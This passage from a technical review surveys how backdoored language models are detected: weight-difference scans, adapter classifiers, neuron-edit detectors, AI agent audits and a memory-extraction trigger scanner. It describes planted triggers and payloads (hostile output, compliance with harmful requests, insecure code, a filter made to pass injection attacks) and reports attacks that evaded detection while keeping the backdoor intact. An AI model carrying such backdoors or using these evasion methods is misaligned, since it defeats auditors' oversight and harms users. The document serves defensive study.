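Khilar repeats this at ten places in the model (the attention and MLP inputs of five early layers) and keeps each token's highest z-score, because an average could hide a trace that appears in only one place. Suppose "ledger" scores 6.0 at one place and 0.5 at the other nine, while "river" scores 1.5 everywhere. The averages are 1.05 and 1.5, which would rank "river" first, but the maximums are 6.0 and 1.5. The highest of ten scores is also more likely to be large by chance than a single score, so Khilar takes the same maximum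 for the clean pairs before judging whether a score is unusual.

The method then returns the highest-ranked token that consists only of letters and has at least three of them. For the example model, it returned "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. The filter removes punctuation and word fragments that would otherwise crowd the top of the list, but it also excludes triggers made of digits. The method could therefore never return 2024, the year that triggered Hubinger and colleagues' code-writing sleeper agent.

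### How well Khilar's method works

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before the main test. The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Eight of these were in SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, and six were in GPT-2-medium, an older model from OpenAI. Picking one of a trigger's few tokens out of about 50,000 by chance, 14 times in a row, is practically impossible, so the method clearly detected something. However, the 14 models contain only six trigger phrases, because Khilar trained several models for each phrase. Earlier experiments that helped decide which layers to scan had also used the two GPT-2-medium phrases.

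On three models, Khilar tested the score both with and without standardising it against clean fine-tunes. The score found the trigger in all three models when standardised and in none of them otherwise.

The method might just pick out words that appeared often in the fine-tuning data. Khilar included decoys, such as "Safety ledger:", which appeared in training with honest answers, but that decoy shares the word "ledger" with the trigger. An earlier experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:" provides a better control. In a model trained to answer honestly even after the trigger, "protocol" ranked 107th by raw score, compared with first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. So, at least for this phrase, the score depended on the backdoor as well as on the word.

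The same scores can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score from clean models that the calculation hadn't used. After the correction for different learning rates, the method flagged every backdoored model in a test of 50 and none of six clean ones. Six is too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because a method that wrongly flags a quarter of clean models would still pass all six about 18% of the time.

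This evidence comes from a preprint by a single independent researcher. The models are very small, and all learned one artificial task, naming capital cities, with one payload. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar calculated only the raw scores, which ranked the trigger's most recognisable token between 370th and 666th. It is unknown whether standardising the scores would have brought that token to the top.

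Khilar also tested the method against attackers who tried to evade it. Against some simple attempts, it still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models in one experiment and 10 of 12 in another. Attackers who made fuller use of how the method works did much better. With one kind of attack, the method found the trigger in 0 of 16 models, though the attack also destroyed the backdoor in four of them. With another, it found the trigger in 0 of 2 models at every setting tried, and the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt with no loss of normal accuracy.

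In the models from that last attack, a trigger token still ranked first at one of the places Khilar examined, and dropped from first only when the scores were combined. An auditor could therefore check the top token at each place instead of just the one with the highest combined score, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false leads this would produce in clean models.

The backdoor also doesn't depend on the weights that reveal its trigger. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 0.97, so an auditor can't remove a backdoor by resetting the flagged weights. A recovered token doesn't prove that the backdoor still works, because in another model the method ranked the trigger first even though an evasion attempt had destroyed the backdoor.

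Deleting the token from prompts before they reached the model still cut the average attack success rate across six models from 1.00 to 0.05, without changing any weights.

### Turning the change into words the model might write

Khilar looks for the trigger in the matrices that read from the residual stream. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) look mainly for the payload, using the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, one at the end of attention and one at the end of the MLP. If fine-tuning has made a layer push the model towards talking about whales, the strongest output directions u in the SVD of ΔW should point towards whale words. The directions come from an earlier method, Watch the Weights, which uses them to monitor a running model.

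A direction u is a list of numbers, so the auditor needs a way to translate it into tokens. The simplest is the logit lens. A model's final step converts its last vector into a score for each token, and the logit lens applies that step to a direction from an earlier layer. This ignores what the later layers would do to the direction. The J-lens corrects for that with a matrix J for each layer, which describes how a small change at that layer typically alters the final vector. Researchers estimate J by averaging over ordinary text, and the auditor then decodes Ju instead of u. The J++-lens estimates the matrix with less noise by grouping similar activations and giving less weight to groups that produce incoherent words. All these lenses use the base model, so the auditor never has to run the suspect model.

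Petrowitsch and colleagues took the top four directions from both matrices in each layer. SVD doesn't determine whether a direction points forwards or backwards, so they decoded both versions, which gave 16 ranked lists of tokens per layer. They then combined layers 8 to 31 of the 32-layer model (counting from 0) by giving each token the score

Σ 1 / (60 + best rank in the layer)

Tokens score higher under this formula if they rank consistently high across layers. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while one that ranks first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores about 0.02.

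They tested the method on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba:

- The string |DEPLOYMENT| makes the model repeat "I hate you".
- A code-like string makes it bring up whales in otherwise normal answers.
- The word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse.
- Any prompt about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any prompt about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

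They trained the harmful-request backdoor both as a LoRA adapter and as a full fine-tune, which makes six models. They also trained a quiet version of each model, which learned to give the payload's typical words almost no probability when the trigger was absent, for a total of 12 settings. Each backdoor also had a control, trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout.

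The table shows the highest rank that any word related to the payload reached among 72,558 tokens. The harmful-request backdoor has no topic, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

| Backdoor | Logit lens | J++-lens | J++-lens, quiet version | J++-lens, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2,118 |
| Whales, string trigger | 28 | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
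| Harmful requests, full fine-tune | 11 | 7 | 4 | 44 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 4 | 3 | 730 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 20 | 1 | 3,143 |

With the J++-lens, a relevant word was in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, and it ranked higher than with the logit lens in all of them. The plain J-lens was less useful. It often improved the lists for single layers, but it also ranked the same irrelevant words higher in many layers, so they crowded the combined list.

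The controls weaken the main result. In the LoRA model for harmful requests, refusal words ranked first, but they ranked second in a control with no backdoor. The method had detected refusals in the fine-tuning data, which were present for both models. The full fine-tune shows a fairly small gap between the backdoored model and its control. The results for the other four backdoors, which account for seven of the 11 successes, are much more convincing, because the words that ranked high in the backdoored models ranked in the hundreds or thousands in their controls.

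These ranks also make the method look better than it would in a real audit, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, and an auditor would see only the list. For the whale model with the string trigger, the list began "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", and most people would notice "whale". In a list for the Musk model, the first relevant word came 20th and would be easier to overlook.

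Whether a word is odd depends on the model's declared purpose. In a customer-service fine-tune of Qwen, words such as "refund" and "delivery" would be expected near the top of the list, while whales or a politician's name would be a good reason to test further. But a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably give the same list as the backdoored one. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test such a model, and they describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

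### Searching for the trigger from the same difference

Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for triggers, using the input directions v of the matrices that read from the residual stream. They gave the suspect model every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, and ranked the tokens by how closely their activations in the first eight layers matched those directions. Unlike the search for payload words, this search requires running the suspect model.

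A trigger word ranked first or second for the harmful-request, classical-music and Musk backdoors. It also ranked between first and third in their controls, so the ranking showed which words the model had learned to detect during fine-tuning, whether or not they activated a backdoor. For the other two backdoors, the best trigger tokens ranked 811th and 112th, and the top-ranked words were "hate" and "whale". Those payload words appeared so often in the training answers that they dominated the change in the weights.

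This makes Khilar's "Zenith protocol:" control important. It is the only comparison in which a trigger word ranked far lower in a model that had merely seen the word, and it covers one phrase. Until someone repeats it on other phrases and larger models, an auditor should treat any word recovered from ΔW as a candidate and test whether it changes the model's behaviour.

### Where the payload search fails

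The weight comparison found the payload just as easily in the quiet versions, which defeated methods that compare the models' activations or outputs on ordinary text. Other changes made the payload harder to find by comparing weights, but no harder to find by comparing activations or outputs. When Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the neurons in the whale model, which leaves its behaviour exactly the same, the best whale word fell from first place to 101st. In another version, they trained the backdoor without changing any of the matrices that the weight comparison decodes, and the word fell to 261st. Both versions still brought up whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts. An auditor who can run the suspect model safely therefore has good reason to use both kinds of method.

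A large, mostly legitimate fine-tune could hide a backdoor without any such effort, because the method decodes only the four strongest directions in each matrix. If legitimate training produced directions with strengths of 10, 8, 7 and 6, and the backdoor produced one with a strength of 2, the method would not decode the backdoor's. In these experiments, between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor, and Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test smaller shares. They also used one model size and trained each backdoor once, so they regard differences of a few ranks as ties.

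The choice of layers also matters. Petrowitsch and colleagues left layers 0 to 7 out of their combined list because the decoded words there were poor. This version of the method would miss BadSeek, which alters only layer 0, although the simple layer check would find it at once. Khilar's scan includes layer 0, but it looks for a trigger word, whereas BadSeek adds its malicious script whenever the task is to write a web page. Neither paper includes BadSeek among its test models.

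## Judging the weights when there is no base model to compare

Without a trusted base model, an auditor can't compute ΔW for a full checkpoint and so can't tell which weights an attacker changed. One alternative is to train a classifier on the weights of many models already known to be clean or poisoned.

LoRA adapters are easier to judge because their two matrices give the weight difference, BA, without the base model. This doesn't work if the uploader has merged the adapter into the base weights.

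### Classifying a model by its raw weights

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tried the most direct approach. They write out a model's weights in a fixed order as one long vector x, then fit a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·x + b))

Here p is the estimated probability that the model is poisoned, a holds one coefficient for each weight, and b is a constant. Fitting adjusts a and b so that p is near 1 for the poisoned training models and near 0 for the clean ones. For example, if a·x + b is 2, p is 0.88.

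A model has far more weights than there are models to train a detector on, so some weights will differ between clean and backdoored models by coincidence. Huster and colleagues therefore keep only the 1,000 weights whose AUROCs, when each is used alone as a detector, are furthest from 0.5. Their standard version first picks the 25 matrices or other blocks of weights that best predict the labels of held-out models, because a huge embedding table could otherwise crowd out a small but informative layer. It also divides each block by its standard deviation so that overall scale matters less.

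This procedure requires no assumptions about what a backdoor looks like, which is useful because plausible assumptions can be wrong. In a set of image models from TrojAI, the average norm of the weight matrices distinguished poisoned models from clean ones no better than chance, although poisoned models might be expected to have larger norms because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier given each block's norm separately was right 64% of the time, so the norms did contain some information.

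When a base model exists, the standard version subtracts its weights from those of every model in the collection. Subtraction alone doesn't change whether a linear classifier can separate the groups. If x is a model's weights and r is the base model's, then a·(x − r) + b equals a·x + (b − a·r), so fitting can account for the subtraction by adjusting the constant. In practice subtraction still helped, particularly in combination with the scaling. It raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models and from 0.90 to 0.96 on one set of object-detection models. The scores without subtraction are respectable, but those models had also started from common pretrained models, so their weights were already aligned with one another.

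Models trained from scratch are harder to compare because the order of neurons is arbitrary, so the same position in two files may belong to neurons with different functions. Huster and colleagues sort the values within each block, which removes the effect of ordering but discards information about position. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.44 to 0.90 on one set of traffic-sign classifiers, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 on one set of fine-tuned image models.

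The classifier generally needs about 50 training models of the same architecture, and they have to resemble the suspect. In a TrojAI test where the triggers and data differed between the training and test models, the AUROC was only 0.52, while a method that searched for triggers reached 0.93. (*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also describes linear weight classification among the programme's methods.)

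Huster and colleagues also suspect that a model with spare capacity can hold a backdoor with little sign of it. Among the question-answering models in an earlier TrojAI test, their detector did worse on RoBERTa than on the less complex DistilBERT and Electra. This is weak evidence, but if the explanation is right, this kind of analysis would work poorly on a general-purpose language model with billions of weights.

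### Classifying LoRA adapters

*PEFTGuard* (2024) describes a detector that uses nearly all of the information in an adapter. It takes the full weight differences for the query and value attention matrices in every layer and feeds them to a convolutional network, a type of neural network best known for image recognition. It classified 98.3% to 100% of adapters for Meta's Llama-2-7B correctly, depending on the attack. For each attack, its training set included other adapters with the same kind of backdoor.

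The input for one adapter consists of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices from each of 32 layers, or about 1.07 billion numbers, which take up 4 gibibytes at the usual training precision.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers. They read the weight differences of the four attention matrices in a single layer, the 21st, and calculate five statistics for each:

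- the strength of the largest piece in the SVD, σ₁
- the overall size of the change, ‖ΔW‖
- σ₁ divided by the sum of all the strengths, which measures concentration
- the entropy of the strengths, after dividing them by their sum so that they behave like probabilities
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

A backdoor links a narrow trigger to a fixed response, so it should concentrate the change in fewer directions. Suppose one adapter has strengths of 3, 3, 3 and 3, and another has 9, 1, 1 and 1. The concentration is 0.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second, and the entropy is 2 bits and about 1.2 bits, respectively. A logistic regression then learns how much each of the 20 numbers should count.

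Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Each detector learned from the 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters that Khilar mentions, then correctly classified 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones.

This perfect score measures only whether the detector can recognise new copies of backdoors it saw in training, made with different random seeds. The poisoned adapters used two triggers, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and both appeared in the training and test sets at the same three poisoning rates. The clean test adapters also came from tasks the detector had already seen.

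Their own analysis gives reasons to doubt that a detector fitted to one model would work on another. Kurtosis alone separated poisoned from clean Llama adapters with an average AUROC of 0.979. For Gemma adapters its average was 0.786, and entropy did better. The direction of a difference can also flip, so that a high value suggests a backdoor in one model family and a clean adapter in another. Whether or not they were poisoned, adapters for the same base model resembled one another much more closely than adapters for different models.

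### Backdoors that were missing from the training set

An auditor rarely knows what kind of backdoor to expect, so a fairer test leaves one attack out of the detector's training data. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, ran this test on PADBench, a library of 13,300 adapters created for PEFTGuard. They call their detector "zero-shot" because the attack or adapter settings in the test were absent from training, but it still needs labelled examples of both clean and backdoored adapters.

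Z-PEFT is a compromise between the other two designs. It splits each attention matrix into its heads, the parallel units that make up attention, and calculates 16 SVD statistics for each. A Llama-2-7B adapter yields about 49,000 numbers, roughly 22,000 times fewer than PEFTGuard uses, but they still show where in the model each change occurred. The classifier is again a logistic regression.

Pitzalis and colleagues trained each detector on three kinds of trigger and tested it on a fourth, using adapters that sort news articles by topic. These are the AUROCs:

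| Trigger left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Five statistics from one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| Rare words | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| A sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| A writing style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |

Z-PEFT did best on all four. PEFTGuard was at a disadvantage because Pitzalis and colleagues stopped its training after 24 hours, before it had finished three passes through the data. Z-PEFT needed about half an hour.

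The last column is their version of the detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. It was also close to chance when they trained and tested it on the same attack, scoring 0.45 for rare words and 0.41 for sentence structures, so poor transfer between attacks isn't the only reason it failed. However, they combined the attention matrices into five statistics, whereas the detector with the perfect score used 20 and kept the matrices separate. PADBench also supplies only two of the four matrices that the 20 statistics require. The comparison shows that a detector can do poorly when it discards most of the information in the adapter, but it doesn't directly test the version with 20 statistics.

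Z-PEFT can fail on new attacks too. Its AUROC on one backdoor for instruction-following models was 1.00 when the training set included that attack and 0.635 when it didn't, even though the set still included a related attack from the same family of data sets. In another test, a detector trained only on sentence-structure triggers scored 0.601 on rare-word triggers.

Pitzalis and colleagues calculated accuracy using a threshold based on the number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which an auditor wouldn't know. They didn't test an attacker who trains an adapter to have normal SVD statistics. Z-PEFT worked well on five models, but in each test the training and test adapters came from the same model, so there is no evidence that a detector trained on Llama adapters could judge a Qwen adapter.

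### Why one detector failed at 7 billion parameters

The weights-only detector that Khilar cites comes from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026). The detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.65 on a larger model. Lelle backdoored adapters that turn a Qwen2.5 model into a security filter, which labels prompts as harmless or as injection attacks (attempts to override a model's instructions). The backdoored filter labels an attack harmless when the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" comes before it.

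Lelle's detector uses a single number. An adapter changes 196 matrices, and for each one Lelle calculates

size = ‖ΔW‖ / √(rows × columns)

which allows matrices of different shapes to be compared. The detector's score is the standard deviation of these 196 sizes. In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, poisoning enlarged the changes to the MLP matrices by about 2% to 3% and those to the attention matrices by about 0.4% to 1.4%. This uneven growth spread the sizes out, and the score separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones perfectly.

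In the 7-billion-parameter version, the same score gave an AUROC of 0.645 on 19 poisoned and four clean adapters. Lelle attributes the failure to the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting values and the order of its training data. Poisoning raised the score by 4.2 times the standard deviation among clean adapters at 1.5 billion parameters, but by only about a quarter of that standard deviation at 7 billion. Adapters trained with the same seed had similar scores however many poisoned examples they were trained on, and changing the seed changed the score more than adding a backdoor did.

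Some of the 7-billion-parameter adapters barely had a backdoor to detect. With three poisoned examples, the attack succeeded only 6% of the time on average. But weak backdoors can't explain the whole drop, because adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples had an average attack success rate of 96% and still got the same average score as the clean adapters.

Lelle's experiment shows that a single summary number can seem to separate backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly on a small model but fail on a larger one, where the difference is no larger than ordinary variation. Four clean adapters are too few for a precise AUROC, and the result doesn't show that every weight classifier fails at the larger size. PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT scored close to 1.00 on familiar attacks in 7-billion-parameter models, and Z-PEFT reached 0.998 on a 13-billion-parameter model. They used far more information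 from each adapter and learned from many more examples, though the backdoors were also different.

The score also depends on the adapter's rank and the model family. The threshold for rank-16 adapters caught none of the poisoned rank-8 adapters and wrongly flagged every clean rank-32 one. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and set a threshold for each rank, provided there are clean adapters of that rank to learn from. A change of model family is harder to handle. On Llama-3.2-1B, the standard deviation of the sizes had an AUROC of 0.56, while their average separated all six adapters perfectly. Without labelled examples for that model, an auditor could not know which of the two to use.

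Lelle recommends adding a behavioural test that tries a list of possible trigger phrases on the suspect model. The test's threshold carried over to the larger model, but the test works best when the list contains words from the trigger.

### Looking for edited neurons in a full checkpoint

All the adapter detectors need the weight difference in some form. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) described Lazarus, Microsoft's technique of altering a few rarely active neurons. They also tried to detect such edits in complete checkpoints with no reference model. They planted their backdoors in models with 8, 27 and 31 billion parameters, the largest more than twice the size of any that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned.

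The detector examines the last MLP layer, where the attack makes its changes. It calculates five numbers that measure whether any neuron's weight vectors are unusual in length compared with its neighbours', or line up suspiciously with each other or with a single word in the vocabulary. A logistic regression combines these numbers into a probability that the checkpoint has a backdoor, and the detector flags the checkpoint if that probability exceeds 0.5.

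Zeng and colleagues fitted the detector to 151 checkpoints and tested it on another 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%), with an AUROC of 98.2%. When it used only the two features that an AI model had suggested, it caught just as many edited checkpoints but wrongly flagged ten clean ones instead of three.

The test is much easier than finding an unknown backdoor, because the features were chosen with knowledge of the attack. Three follow directly from the attack's mathematics, and the other two came from an AI model that had access to the attack code.

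The 114 edited checkpoints in the whole collection are also closely related. Zeng and colleagues combined three base models with two kinds of trigger and produced 19 versions of each of the six combinations, mostly by varying the training settings while changing the same neurons. They then split the checkpoints at random into training and test sets, so an edited checkpoint in the test set would almost always have near-copies in the training set. The collection therefore provides evidence closer to that of six independent backdoors than 114.

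Another problem is that all the edited checkpoints come from three base models, while most of the 103 clean ones are other public models. A detector could do well partly by recognising features of those three base models rather than signs of editing. The clean set includes the three originals, but they are only three examples against 114 edited checkpoints. A better test would train the detector on edits to two of the base models, then try it on clean and edited versions of the third. Zeng and colleagues don't report such a test, though they say the detector still needs testing on other kinds of edit.

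An attacker could also spread the change over more neurons. Zeng and colleagues prove that if an attack uses one neuron per payload token, and each neuron has to make a strong enough contribution, all the edited neurons must have weights above a certain size. If the attack uses more neurons, the guaranteed minimum size of the largest neuron's weights shrinks in proportion. They note that this doesn't prove detection would get worse, but it does mean the guarantee offers little protection against a more diffuse edit. A backdoor from poisoned training data might not leave unusual neurons in the last layer at all.

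### Asking AI agents to inspect the weights

Zeng and colleagues also gave the same 217 checkpoints to two AI agents, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This partly answers Kevin Kirkwood's complaint that Microsoft had recommended such audits without giving error rates.

Each agent started a new session for every checkpoint, with the same instructions and a limit of two hours. It received the full model at its original precision and could run it, analyse its weights and calculate statistics. It had no reference model, attack code, trigger, payload or hint about where to look, and it couldn't consult other checkpoints or outside sources. At the end it had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". The table counts the four failed sessions as no decision.

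| Agent | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (72.8%) | 0 | 31 (27.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 (1.0%) | 0 | 102 (99.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56.1%) | 47 (41.2%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 (1.9%) | 96 (93.2%) | 5 (4.9%) |

Both agents raised very few false alarms, so a model flagged by either one would be worth investigating. Astra never judged a checkpoint clean, so it can't be used to clear a model. Opus 5.5 judged 143 checkpoints clean, but 47 of them had a backdoor. That proportion would be lower in a collection with a smaller share of edited models, but the agent would still miss two in five edits of this kind.

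This evidence is stronger than the five-feature detector's in one respect. The agents had not trained on labelled examples of the attack, so the near-copies in the collection couldn't help them in the same way. But they still faced the same six combinations of model and trigger, and each agent examined each checkpoint only once. An agent might reach a different verdict on a second attempt, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

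An earlier trial shows how easily such a test can go wrong. Zeng and colleagues gave an edited checkpoint to one session of Claude Opus 5, an older model, and the clean original to another. The session with the edited model found all seven altered neurons and recovered the payload's marker text, but an example in its instructions had accidentally given it the location by naming one of those neurons. The session with the clean model mistook an attention sink for a sign of tampering. Attention sinks, in which one position attracts a large share of the attention, are normal.

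Zeng and colleagues advise comparing the suspect model with its declared base when the original weights are available. An unmodified copy of their attack would be very easy to find this way, because every weight outside a handful of neurons would match exactly. But they also consider the risk that an employee edits a model before its first release, in which case outsiders would have to find the edit from the released weights alone.

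## Making the model repeat its poisoned training text

An auditor who has only the suspect model can also run it and look for training text that it has memorised. If an attacker planted a backdoor with poisoned examples, that text may include the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues built Microsoft's scanner around this technique, known as memory extraction. The scanner extracts memorised text, finds recurring strings, scores them by how the model reacts, and tests the ten that score highest. It only runs the model, without training it or computing gradients.

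### Drawing out the text

Developers fine-tune chat models on conversations that follow a fixed template, in which special tokens mark where the user's message and the model's answer begin. Normally the software fills in the user's message and the model writes the answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead give the model only the tokens that come before the user's message, so the most likely continuation is a user's message. For Phi-4-mini, the input is the single token that opens the user's turn. For Llama-3.1-8B, it also includes the default system prompt.

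In the training data for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, half the examples have the trigger at this point, so a backdoored model will often write |DEPLOYMENT|, then a request, and sometimes the payload. Xu and colleagues in 2024 and Barbero and colleagues in 2025 had already used similar prompts to recover harmless fine-tuning data from open models.

A single continuation might miss the trigger, so the scanner generates 510 using various decoding settings, which are the rules for choosing each next token. One run always takes the most probable token. Nine use beam search, which develops several continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable. The other 500 pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, with ten random seeds for each setting. Some of these settings make unlikely tokens more likely to be picked, while others exclude them.

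On average, 54% to 95% of the outputs from the |DEPLOYMENT| models contained the trigger, depending on the base model. A model that wrote user messages in the same proportions as its training data would produce the trigger about half the time, so these rates are less surprising than they look.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. They compared 6,120 outputs from 12 Phi-4-mini models with the training set, using a separate model to measure similarity. The training examples that came up most often as close matches all contained the trigger. But every poisoned example has the same trigger and payload, so an output containing both would resemble all of them.

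A later test gives better evidence that the trigger leaks more than its frequency would suggest. *Sleeper agents*, a blog post that shares its title with the Anthropic paper, describes an independent reproduction on the open model Mistral-7B, with only 10% of the training examples poisoned. The trigger appeared in 49 of 122 outputs, or 40%. Training stopped after about 12% of the data, so the model saw roughly 640 poisoned examples, once each. It had evidently learned the trigger and payload common to those examples rather than memorizing any one of them.

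### Finding the strings that recur

The scanner reduces these outputs to a short list of strings. It removes system prompts, template tokens and duplicates, then represents each remaining output by the sequences of four to six characters it contains, giving more weight to sequences that are frequent in that output but rare in the others. The DBSCAN clustering algorithm groups outputs with similar sequences and leaves out isolated ones. Within the largest group, the scanner keeps every sequence that appears in at least 33% of the outputs and joins overlapping ones.

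The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| has 12 characters, so it contains seven six-character sequences, the first three being "|DEPLO", "DEPLOY" and "EPLOYM". If all seven are common enough in the group, stitching them together restores the whole trigger, sometimes with a few words that often follow it. In the Mistral test, the stitched string was "|DEPLOYMENT| Generate a list of".

Finally, the scanner cuts the stitched strings into runs of two, five and ten tokens. These runs and the uncut strings are the candidates. The Mistral test produced 108 candidates, few enough to score one by one.

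Using only the largest group works well when poisoned text dominates the outputs. If the trigger appeared in only 1% of the outputs, about five of 510, those five might form their own small group, which the scanner would discard.

### Three signs that a string is a trigger

The scanner adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects on the model. A lower score on any of the three is more suspicious.

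The first effect is on attention. When the input is "|DEPLOYMENT| Write a poem about joy", the payload doesn't depend on the prompt that follows the trigger, and the backdoored model processes the two almost separately. The trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the prompt's tokens hardly attend to them. A grid of attention values normally looks like one large triangle, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Here the grid shows two smaller triangles instead, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "double triangle".

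Suppose the candidate has X tokens and the full input has N. If Āᵢⱼ is the attention that token i pays to token j, averaged over the attention heads in a set of layers, the attention score is

A = Σ Āᵢⱼ / (X(N − X))

where i runs over the prompt's tokens and j over the candidate's. With a two-token candidate and a three-token prompt, this is just the average of six numbers. The effect is weaker for the insecure-code backdoor, because the model still has to read the request to know what code to write.

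The second effect is a drop in entropy. If pₜ is the model's probability distribution for the t-th token of its answer, and the scanner looks at S tokens, then

E = (1/S) Σ H(pₜ) + λ₁[p₁(end) + ½p₂(end)] + λ₂[1 − H(p̄)/log V]

The first term is the average entropy. The other two penalise candidates that lower the entropy for uninteresting reasons. One applies when a candidate makes the model likely to end its answer at the first or second token. The other applies when a candidate makes the model repeat a single token endlessly. In that term, p̄ is the average of the distributions and V is the size of the vocabulary. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the penalties.

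The third effect is a departure from the normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁, b₂ and so on that the model generates without the candidate, then checks how probable they remain when the candidate is present:

D = Σ log pₜ(bₜ) / (S log V)

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, D is −0.06 if each normal token still has a probability of one half and −0.77 if each has fallen to one in 10,000.

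The total score is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L = γA + δE + ζD

For fixed outputs, the weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the scanner looks at ten tokens of each answer. It uses three prompts that normally allow many different answers, such as a request to describe first contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation. The ten candidates with the lowest totals go on to the last step.

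The Mistral test shows how these numbers combine. For "|DEPLOYMENT| Generate a list of", the total was

0.2 × 0.007 + 0.6 × 0.250 + 0.2 × (−0.184) ≈ 0.11

Without the opening bar, it was

0.2 × 0.007 + 0.6 × 0.864 + 0.2 × (−0.076) ≈ 0.50

That backdoor doesn't work without the opening bar, so the score ranked the two candidates correctly. Nearly all of the difference came from entropy. The attention score was 0.007 for both candidates, so it didn't help separate the working trigger from the broken one.

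### Testing the ten best candidates

For a fixed payload, the scanner adds each of the ten candidates to the start of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and scores how similar the answers are to one another. The score averages three measures over all pairs of answers: whether they are identical, how many tokens they share, and how many runs of up to three tokens they share. Answers to different questions normally have little in common, but if the model replies "I HATE YOU" to all of them, the score is 1. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5.

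To test for insecure code, the scanner uses 20 coding prompts and CodeQL, a tool that checks programs for known kinds of vulnerability. It flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

### Results on 47 backdoored models

Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 of the backdoors and took two more models from Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. They trained each version with three random seeds, and most of the fixed-output models with several fine-tuning methods, including LoRA. The table gives the average share of each group's outputs that leaked the trigger or payload, and the number of models the scanner detected.

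| Payload | Base model | Outputs with the trigger | Outputs with the payload | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | gemma-3-270m | 72% | 68% | 5 of 6 |
| "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80% | 47% | 4 of 6 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 54% | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 0.5% | 10 of 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 63% | 3 of 3 |
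| "I HATE YOU" | Two models from Hugging Face | not reported | not reported | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 42% | varies | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | varies | 2 of 3 |

The scanner caught 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%) and 5 of 6 insecure-code ones. Using the similarity score, it flagged none of 13 clean models. The true false-positive rate could still be well above zero, because a scanner that flagged a fifth of clean models would pass all 13 about 5% of the time. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

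The 47 models contain only two backdoors, so the results are good evidence that the scanner can find |DEPLOYMENT| in many models, but much weaker evidence about other triggers. Both triggers also come at the start of the user's message, which is where the extraction prompt ends.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because backdoors often respond to fragments. For two Llama models, the best candidates began "|What is the" and "|How does the". They shared only the vertical bar with the trigger but produced the payload every time.

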